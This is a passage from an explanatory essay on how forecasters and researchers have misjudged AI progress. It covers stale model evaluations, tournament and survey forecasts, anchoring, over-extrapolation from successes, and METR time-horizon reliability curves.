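Medical research has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. Across 5,775 records in PubMed, the main index of medical research, the mean lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in spring 2026.

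Part of the rise came from models ageing. Once a company stops updating a model, the model gets a quarter older every quarter, so the lag grows even if researchers keep using the same models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. It actually grew by 0.329, so the switch to newer models offset 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753).

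Randomised trials, which doctors generally consider the strongest evidence, had some of the longest delays. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. A doctor who sensibly trusts only trials will therefore have an especially outdated picture of the technology.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than to how long trials take. About 62% of the trials used a discontinued family of models, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. This conclusion seems too strong. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in spring 2023, when it was current, and published two years later would count as having studied a discontinued family, even though the trial caused the delay. The comparison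 among families still in development also includes only 22 trials.

Vague model names make the results of both studies less certain. Many researchers write only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on several different models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues put "ChatGPT" in the same category as GPT-3.5, and that category covers more than a third of their records. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted it as GPT-3.5 in their main analysis. When they instead inferred the model from the date, their median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01, so vague naming accounts for only part of the gap.

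### What forecasters expected in 2021 and 2022

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI, even though they look up current results before making predictions. In August 2021, a research group at Berkeley asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of contest problems that the group had created. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and at least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models.

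The forecasters predicted 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their probability distribution. They also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. However, progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The best score before that was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' longer-range prediction, that models would not pass 50% until 2025, is harder to excuse.

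The second round went better. In July 2022 the group's leader published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were near the middle. He had listed the ways in which scores might improve, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, although the group's leader calculated that combining two existing models' methods would already give 74.2%. Two questions are too few to tell whether anyone had learned to forecast AI, especially since MATH scores didn't leap again as they had in 2022.

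A larger test began in the same year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI and climate. Between June and October 2022 they made forecasts, argued with one another and revised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what eventually happened:

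| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster can give 9% to something that happens and still be well calibrated, because events given 9% should happen about one time in eleven. Four such misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor calibration, although they aren't independent, because a method that improves models' mathematics in general will raise both MATH scores and olympiad results.

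The superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions with known answers, so these errors don't mean that the superforecasters were poor forecasters. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

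### The 2025 survey

More recent forecasts were much more accurate. AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. The last column of this table shows the rise that the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the actual rise, so a figure below 100% means the forecast was too close to the starting value.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise / actual rise |
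|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (at first 55.0%) | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% (at first 2.0%) | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
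| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Over 600% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The OSWorld forecast was reasonably close, though the organisers changed most of the benchmark's tasks in July 2025, so its starting value and its result come from partly different tests. Forecasts were much too low for Cybench and revenue, and too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

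The respondents' stated uncertainty was mostly sensible too. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of these ranges contained it for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue.

Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench Verified scores did not get closer to 90%, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty questions a more likely explanation, since it implies that honest solutions can score at most around 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

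Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's channels, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of the public or of participants in the 2022 tournament. Their good results may mean that forecasting has improved since 2021, or only that AI Digest's readers already expected fast progress. But respondents with long timelines did as well as those with short ones, so a belief in imminent superhuman AI does not explain the forecasts' accuracy.

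### Two starting values that were out of date

The survey is the closest thing to direct evidence of anchoring in AI forecasts, because two of the starting values it gave respondents were out of date.

The $4.7 billion for revenue used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents explained that they had taken the starting value and multiplied it by two or three. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times $4.7 billion, and 3.4 times $6.4 billion would have been about $21.8 billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 overall, which divides into two parts:

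30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40.

The outdated starting value therefore accounts for about half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.75 in 2025 and the forecasters expected 3.4. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, noting that even tripling a starting value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

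For SWE-bench Verified, the survey originally listed an Amazon coding agent's score of 55%. Several weeks later, its organisers added the 71.7% scored by OpenAI's o3. Some people who gave low forecasts were still reasoning from 55%. This must have pulled the median forecast down, but the median was still too high.

These cases show that people base their forecasts on the figure they are given, so an error in it carries over. They don't quite show anchoring, because someone who has no better figure than $4.7 billion is right to start there. To detect anchoring, the organisers would have had to tell respondents the correct figure and check whether the old one still lowered their forecasts. An even better test would randomly assign some respondents to see the old figure before the correct one, and the rest to see only the correct one.

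FrontierMath comes a little closer to such a test, because the best score jumped from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the jump and about 10% above it afterwards. This looks more like a slight overreaction to a sudden success than anchoring on an early failure. The 24% score, which came from OpenAI's own evaluation, was also somewhat high. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

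### Other explanations for the low forecasts

If anchoring were the main cause, forecasts would be too close to the starting value wherever people know that value. The record doesn't match this prediction well. In the 2025 survey, two medians were far too low, one was somewhat low, two were nearly perfect and two were too high. In the 2022 tournament, people who underestimated AI expected carbon capture to grow many times over.

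Outdated information explains some errors better than anchoring does. Superforecasters in the tournament first gave only a 5% chance to MATH scores above 55%, because they had not taken Minerva's score of 50.3% into account. They raised their forecasts considerably once they did, but their final forecasts were still too low, so outdated information can't be the whole explanation.

Caution may well explain the rest. Superforecasters succeed largely by assuming that dramatic changes are rare, and on most questions they are right. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Someone who has learned from hundreds of questions that the status quo usually holds will give a low probability to an olympiad gold medal, even without anchoring on an early score. On Cybench, some respondents were cautious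 because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The trend itself can also change. Nobody could have predicted Minerva's leap by extending a line through earlier MATH scores, because there were only two or three, all very low. The forecasters' mistake in 2021 was to be so confident with so little data. LAMBADA, an earlier test of language prediction, gave some warning. Its top score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction, almost the same rise as on MATH. That example was noticed only in hindsight, so it proves little alone, but a survey of many benchmarks' first years would have supported a much wider range of forecasts.

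Anchoring may still have contributed to the low forecasts. Hypermind showed its forecasters the current scores, and one participant later suspected that this had lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. None of these records is enough to distinguish that effect from ordinary caution. The best-documented causes are missing information and real changes of pace, so blaming anchoring for a low forecast requires ruling those out first.

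### Abilities that are not yet on the chart

Besides anchoring on numbers, people may anchor on what AI can do now, assuming that future systems will do the same things, only better. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that this leads forecasters to underestimate AI badly over periods longer than a few years. Erdil accepts that extending a trend works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. But tasks that it can't do at all have no trend to extend, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those.

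His evidence is mainly historical. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne thought computers would be limited to work whose rules a programmer could specify. Systems that learn from examples soon went beyond that limit. In the following years some economists described AI as a technology for making predictions cheaply, shortly before it began to write text and draw pictures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

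Erdil makes the same criticism of Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation is roughly

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating × a productivity gain of 17.6% ≈ 0.8%.

Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time. But the 20% is the share of tasks those models could affect, and the calculation holds it constant for a decade. If AI came to affect 60% of tasks and nothing else changed, the answer would triple.

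The historical examples are much more persuasive about the direction of the error than about its size. Erdil selected forecasts that had failed and did not count how often people predicted new abilities that did not arrive. The forum post *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* makes a similar but simpler case by treating the arrival of new skills as itself a trend, and it has the same gap. Readers can't tell from a list of past surprises which ability will come next, or when.

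For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain instead. Companies can already match the brain's estimated computing power, the computation in a human upbringing and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person sees, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil supposes that finding one will take between the computation used on AI so far (perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and an upper limit on what evolution could have used (10⁴⁵). He treats every factor of ten in that range as equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves 20% to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then raises this by an unspecified amount because companies can make up for a worse algorithm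 with more computing power.

This number is much less certain than the calculation suggests. The upper limit comes from thermodynamics, not from an estimate of how much search is needed. If the limit were 10³⁶ and the starting point 10³⁰, the same method would give 50% before the discount. The thousandfold growth in computation is also an extrapolation of the kind the method is supposed to replace. Judging how hard tasks are can also lead to forecasts that are too high. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's account of the 2025 survey had thought a forecast of 75% on FrontierMath reasonable, partly because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The result was 40.7%.

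Even people who agree that new abilities will appear can disagree by decades about when. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to push American economic growth above 5% a year only around 2055 to 2060, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected it around 2035 to 2040. Erdil's argument is a good reason not to assume that abilities AI lacks now will always be missing, but it doesn't show when they will appear.

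### How to check a claim that AI cannot do something

A claim that AI can't diagnose patients should specify which model version was tested, in what month, and whether it had reasoning and tools. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that authors could supply most of this in about two sentences, and they have published a free tool that looks up how far a paper's model was from the frontier. If the details are missing, the age of the test gives a rough idea of how much could have changed. At 12.5 ECI points a year, the frontier moves about 19 points in eighteen months, more than twice the distance between o1 and GPT-5.

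Forecasters also need to know the date of a starting value. Someone who took the survey's $4.7 billion as a December figure and tripled it would have predicted $14.1 billion for December 2025. But the figure dated from August, so the forecast needed to cover sixteen months of growth, which at the same rate gives 4.7 × 3^(16/12), or $20.3 billion.

The most direct way to find out whether an old failure still holds is to give the same tasks to a current model, and to the original model if it is still available. If the old model fails again and the new one succeeds, the claim was true but no longer is. If both succeed, the original test probably didn't show everything the model could do. If several generations of models fail under good test conditions, the limitation is real. If a full rerun is too expensive, a sample of the tasks is often enough to distinguish a score near 10% from one near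 60%.

It helps to look at how fast a score is changing before looking at its level, because the trend leads people to ask where the score is going. People who first hear that models solve 35% of a set of hacking tasks tend to think of them as poor hackers. Several respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low didn't consider the rate of change and reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed. When a benchmark has only a couple of scores near zero, as MATH did in 2021, the measured rate is almost meaningless, and a better guide is how quickly scores rose on other benchmarks that models had also failed at first.

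## Anchoring on current successes

In January 1954, a computer at IBM's New York headquarters translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. According to IBM's press release, the system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. In the same release, the project's linguist, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, predicted that machines might be translating important subjects in several languages in "five, perhaps three years". Twelve years later, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

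Dostert extrapolated from a few dozen chosen sentences to language in general, from a demonstration to useful work, and from a recent advance to a predicted date. People still draw the same kinds of inferences from AI's successes. Any of these inferences can turn out to be right, but a success alone is weak evidence for them.

### From one result to general ability

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Superforecasters in 2022 had thought this very unlikely, so it was a big surprise to anyone whose view of AI dated from then. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that the results added little to what people already knew in June 2025.

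The analysis relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Both models solved it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. A more specialised Google system, AlphaProof, had solved one rated 40 the year before. The five problems solved in July were all easier than these, and the sixth was far harder. A model that could solve problems rated up to 30 and one that could solve problems rated up to 45 would both have scored five out of six.

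Reliability improved. Each model had a single submission, and its five proofs contained no logical gaps. This is a real achievement because the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so they couldn't use software to check them automatically.

Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, which is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no publicly available model solved it, and the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen explains in one sentence. The models may also have had new abilities that these six problems could not reveal. Anyone who concluded from such uninformative results that AI had improved little would have been badly surprised by 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

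### From one kind of work to another

Even a success that reveals a new ability may not extend to other kinds of work. METR, for example, found time horizons for visual computer use that were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. How far behind this puts computer use depends on how fast each horizon is growing. The gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is a delay of 21 to 27 months if both horizons double every four months. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

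METR estimates that Tesla's self-driving system improved at only about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with three a year for a quantity that doubles every four months. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows about fivefold every year (2^2.4), so AI progress on software tasks is a poor guide to when cars will drive themselves.

The computer-use estimate is rough because METR had only overall scores for the OSWorld benchmark and had to assume that success fell with task length at the same rate as in its software tests. Part of the gap may also have had a narrow cause, since OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. By the end of 2025, the best systems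 had almost matched that human score, though on a partly changed set of tasks.

AI performance also varies widely within software engineering. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of that year AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A commenter on the post objected that models do well on these tasks partly because the work is easy to split up and delegate. On that view, models would perform less impressively on a task that a large team with little background knowledge could not divide up. An AI system that can rebuild a large program may therefore not be able to run a year-long research project.

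### From test scores to practical effects

Language models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory biology when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether access to them helped beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks:

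| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture alone, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with language models was 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 2.25 (27% versus 12%), which is inside that interval, so the trial doesn't rule out the relative benefit they predicted. But it rules out the 27% success rate they predicted for people with language models, because only four of the 77 finished, rather than about 21.

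Other results in the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

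The trial is therefore good evidence against assuming that models with expert-level test scores could turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but poor evidence that the models were useless. It also can't show what 2026 models would do. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often can't phrase precise questions or spot wrong answers. The models frequently supplied incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and 40% of the people with access never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so low use doesn't fully explain the result.

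Among people who already know their trade, the evidence for a practical benefit is stronger, but most of the gain disappears before it reaches a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. For developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, activity rose to these multiples:

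| Measure | Multiple of activity without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits thus rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and launching a product. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, one stage looks like this:

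output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

With code and effort both at 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise output to only 1.26. Beyond 2.8, more code adds almost nothing to output until people can review it faster or AI takes over some of the reviewing.

Demand didn't keep up either. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications across the four marketplaces they examined, though the size of the increase varied widely. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the marketplaces. The applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

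This study covers newer tools and far more people than the laboratory trial, but developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and repeated the analysis on non-AI tools to check for this. They could not measure quality directly, and they counted a major new version the same as a minor fix. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use. The 30% is still a substantial gain, and a better starting point than 180% for estimating how much AI increases the output of finished software. Neither figure can be carried over to other professions.

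### From recent progress to a date

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in the journal *Operations Research* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had good reason to be impressed by recent progress, because their own program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. But a computer did not beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

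Machines eventually learned to translate too, so Dostert and the two computer scientists were wrong about the timing rather than about what was possible. These examples are as selective as Erdil's list of surprises in the other direction, so grading a set of predictions that someone wrote down in advance is a better test.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains many dated predictions that can be checked against events. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

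At 65% of the predicted pace, events predicted for the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, would take 21/0.65, or 32 months, and arrive in late 2027. Events predicted for the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. The graders expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% is a rough figure. It weights each category of prediction equally. Weighting each prediction equally instead raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The result for coding time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

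The starting point can also be wrong. AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Correcting that estimate made progress look slower, even though AI's contribution did increase over the year. In a later update, the group raised its estimate of the overall pace from 65% to roughly 70–90%. It had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up.

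### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* documents weaker statements. Anthropic wrote in its formal submission to the US government that such systems "could emerge as soon as" that period, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that they could also take much longer. Only the stated expectation would fail if such systems didn't arrive by early 2027.

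Redwood's author therefore proposed tests for powerful AI. It should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all remote scientific research work at any given company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. In late 2025, the author gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

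The author also worked out what should happen along the way if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of engineering task that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |

AI would fully automate research engineering by December 2026 and the rest of AI research by February 2027. These milestones come from compressing 27 months of *AI 2027* into 17, so progress would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as in that scenario. The latest grading puts the actual pace of progress slower than the scenario's.

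Evidence on the individual milestones is mixed. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI was making them four times as fast at coding, which would have put the company ahead of schedule. But people may overestimate their own speed-up, and outside estimates in the AI Futures Project's update are lower. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.7 times for all AI research labour. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

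Task length is clearer evidence. Redwood guessed that the horizon for engineering work inside an AI company is about half of METR's. Astra's horizon of about a working week on METR's newer tasks would then correspond to two and a half days in September 2026. That exceeds the March milestone but is well short of the two weeks expected in June, and far short of many months. Powerful AI by early 2027 therefore looks unlikely, although Redwood's deadline has not passed.

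Amodei's more recent forecast allows more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability, held for "only a year or two longer", which implies mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some Anthropic employees expect something similar. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in autumn 2026 that superhuman AI could appear within 15 months, according to UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати*, a Ukrainian news report. He described this as his own forecast, not the company's.

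### When sceptics were too cautious

Sceptics have also had to revise their forecasts. Redwood's author had extended METR's trend to a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but Astra apparently passed that in September with about 40 hours. In 2026 the author nearly doubled their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Another forecaster, who later joined METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the forecaster wrote that the software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

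OpenAI's revenue grew faster than even *AI 2027* predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. A later comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, said revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. This growth is evidence that AI's successes go beyond test results, because customers were paying for something they valued. But it doesn't show that the technology will arrive on the scenario's dates. A company can earn much more by selling existing abilities to more customers, and the same scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

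The OSWorld result also shows that a gap isn't necessarily permanent. Gaps may close quickly when a specific fault causes many of the failures and software can easily check each attempt, because developers can then train models on many similar tasks. METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always have these advantages over real work. Models' performance on two benchmarks may therefore converge in a year while their performance on a job still lags behind.

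### How to check a claim based on a success

A success is easier to interpret when we know how many attempts it took. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four tries at each olympiad problem. For each try, the model generated 32 solutions and picked one by judging them against each other, which made 128 solutions per problem. A model that solves a problem only one time in ten has a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of producing at least one correct solution in 32 independent attempts. This is useful if the model or a checker can recognise the correct solution, but it is a much weaker result than solving the problem in one attempt. Cost estimates should include the failed attempts and the time people spend checking them.

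The next step is to look for failures on nearby tasks. If a model has written a large program with a complete set of automatic tests, a good follow-up is a program of similar size whose quality only a person can judge. If it has solved a problem presented as text, it could be given the same problem as a diagram. Changing one feature at a time shows how far the success extends and which feature limits it. In the laboratory trial, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to choose the right DNA fragments for cloning. Someone who had seen only the cell-culture results would have expected the models to do much better on the other steps.

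Finally, a reader should find out who chose the example and what they left out. IBM's 1954 sentences all had to fit a vocabulary of 250 words, so they could not show how the system would handle an ordinary newspaper. A company announcing a new model can choose its best result from hundreds. Evaluators without a product to sell also have to choose, and METR's Thomas Kwa says they mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. A fairer method would be to list the tasks a group of workers did in a month, pick some at random before running the model, and publish every result.

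## How success rates fall as tasks lengthen and standards rise

A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours fails about half of 16-hour tasks, which is too many for most paid work. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical or mistakes are hard to spot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with confidence. Anyone who needs a 95% or 99% horizon has to calculate it from an assumed curve relating success rate to task length, and the result depends heavily on the curve chosen.

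### A constant risk of failure

The simplest assumption is that a model runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this to explain METR's results. If *q* is the chance of getting through one minute without a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through *t* minutes is *q*^*t*. At the 50% horizon *h*, this chance is one half, so *q* = 2^(−1/*h*) and

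chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with *h* as the half-life. Statisticians call the risk of failing in the next moment, for something that has survived so far, its hazard, so this is the constant-hazard model. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any required success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32*h*, the 90% horizon 0.15*h* and the 99% horizon 0.0145*h*. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

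Ord explains this decline by treating a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Because the model has only one parameter, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

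### The logistic curve

METR's own curve has a second parameter, *β*, which describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR,

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. If *β* is 0.5, the fractions are 1/16 and 1/9,801. A modest error in the steepness therefore causes a very large error in the 99% horizon.

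### A worked example

On METR's 228-task suite, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The constant-hazard model needs only the 16 hours. For the logistic curve, the two horizons together determine the steepness:

*β* = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1) ≈ 0.84.

| Required success rate | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with logistic curve |
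|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds |

Nobody has measured either of the 99% figures. METR reads the 80% horizon off a logistic curve, so the logistic curve's exact match at 80% is no evidence that the curve is right. For the same reason, the constant-hazard model's miss at 80% is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

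A user with a particular task in mind can run the calculation the other way:

| Task length | Success with constant hazard | Success with logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 64% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 24% |

The two curves differ by seven percentage points on an eight-hour task. But on a one-hour task, one curve predicts that 1 in 24 attempts will fail and the other predicts 1 in 11. That difference could determine whether someone has to check all the work.

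The 16-hour figure is inexact, and correcting it could move the two models' 99% horizons in opposite directions. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon were still 3.1 hours, the constant-hazard model would double the 99% horizon to 28 minutes. The logistic model would cut it to about 50 seconds, because a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a flatter slope.

Extrapolating to a 99% success rate is unstable in practice. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%, which implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds on a logistic curve. On the same kind of curve, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was a third longer than Opus 4.6's, and its 99% horizon was 13 times as long. Noise in the slopes is a much more likely explanation than such a large improvement in reliability within a few months.

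### Evidence on which curve is right

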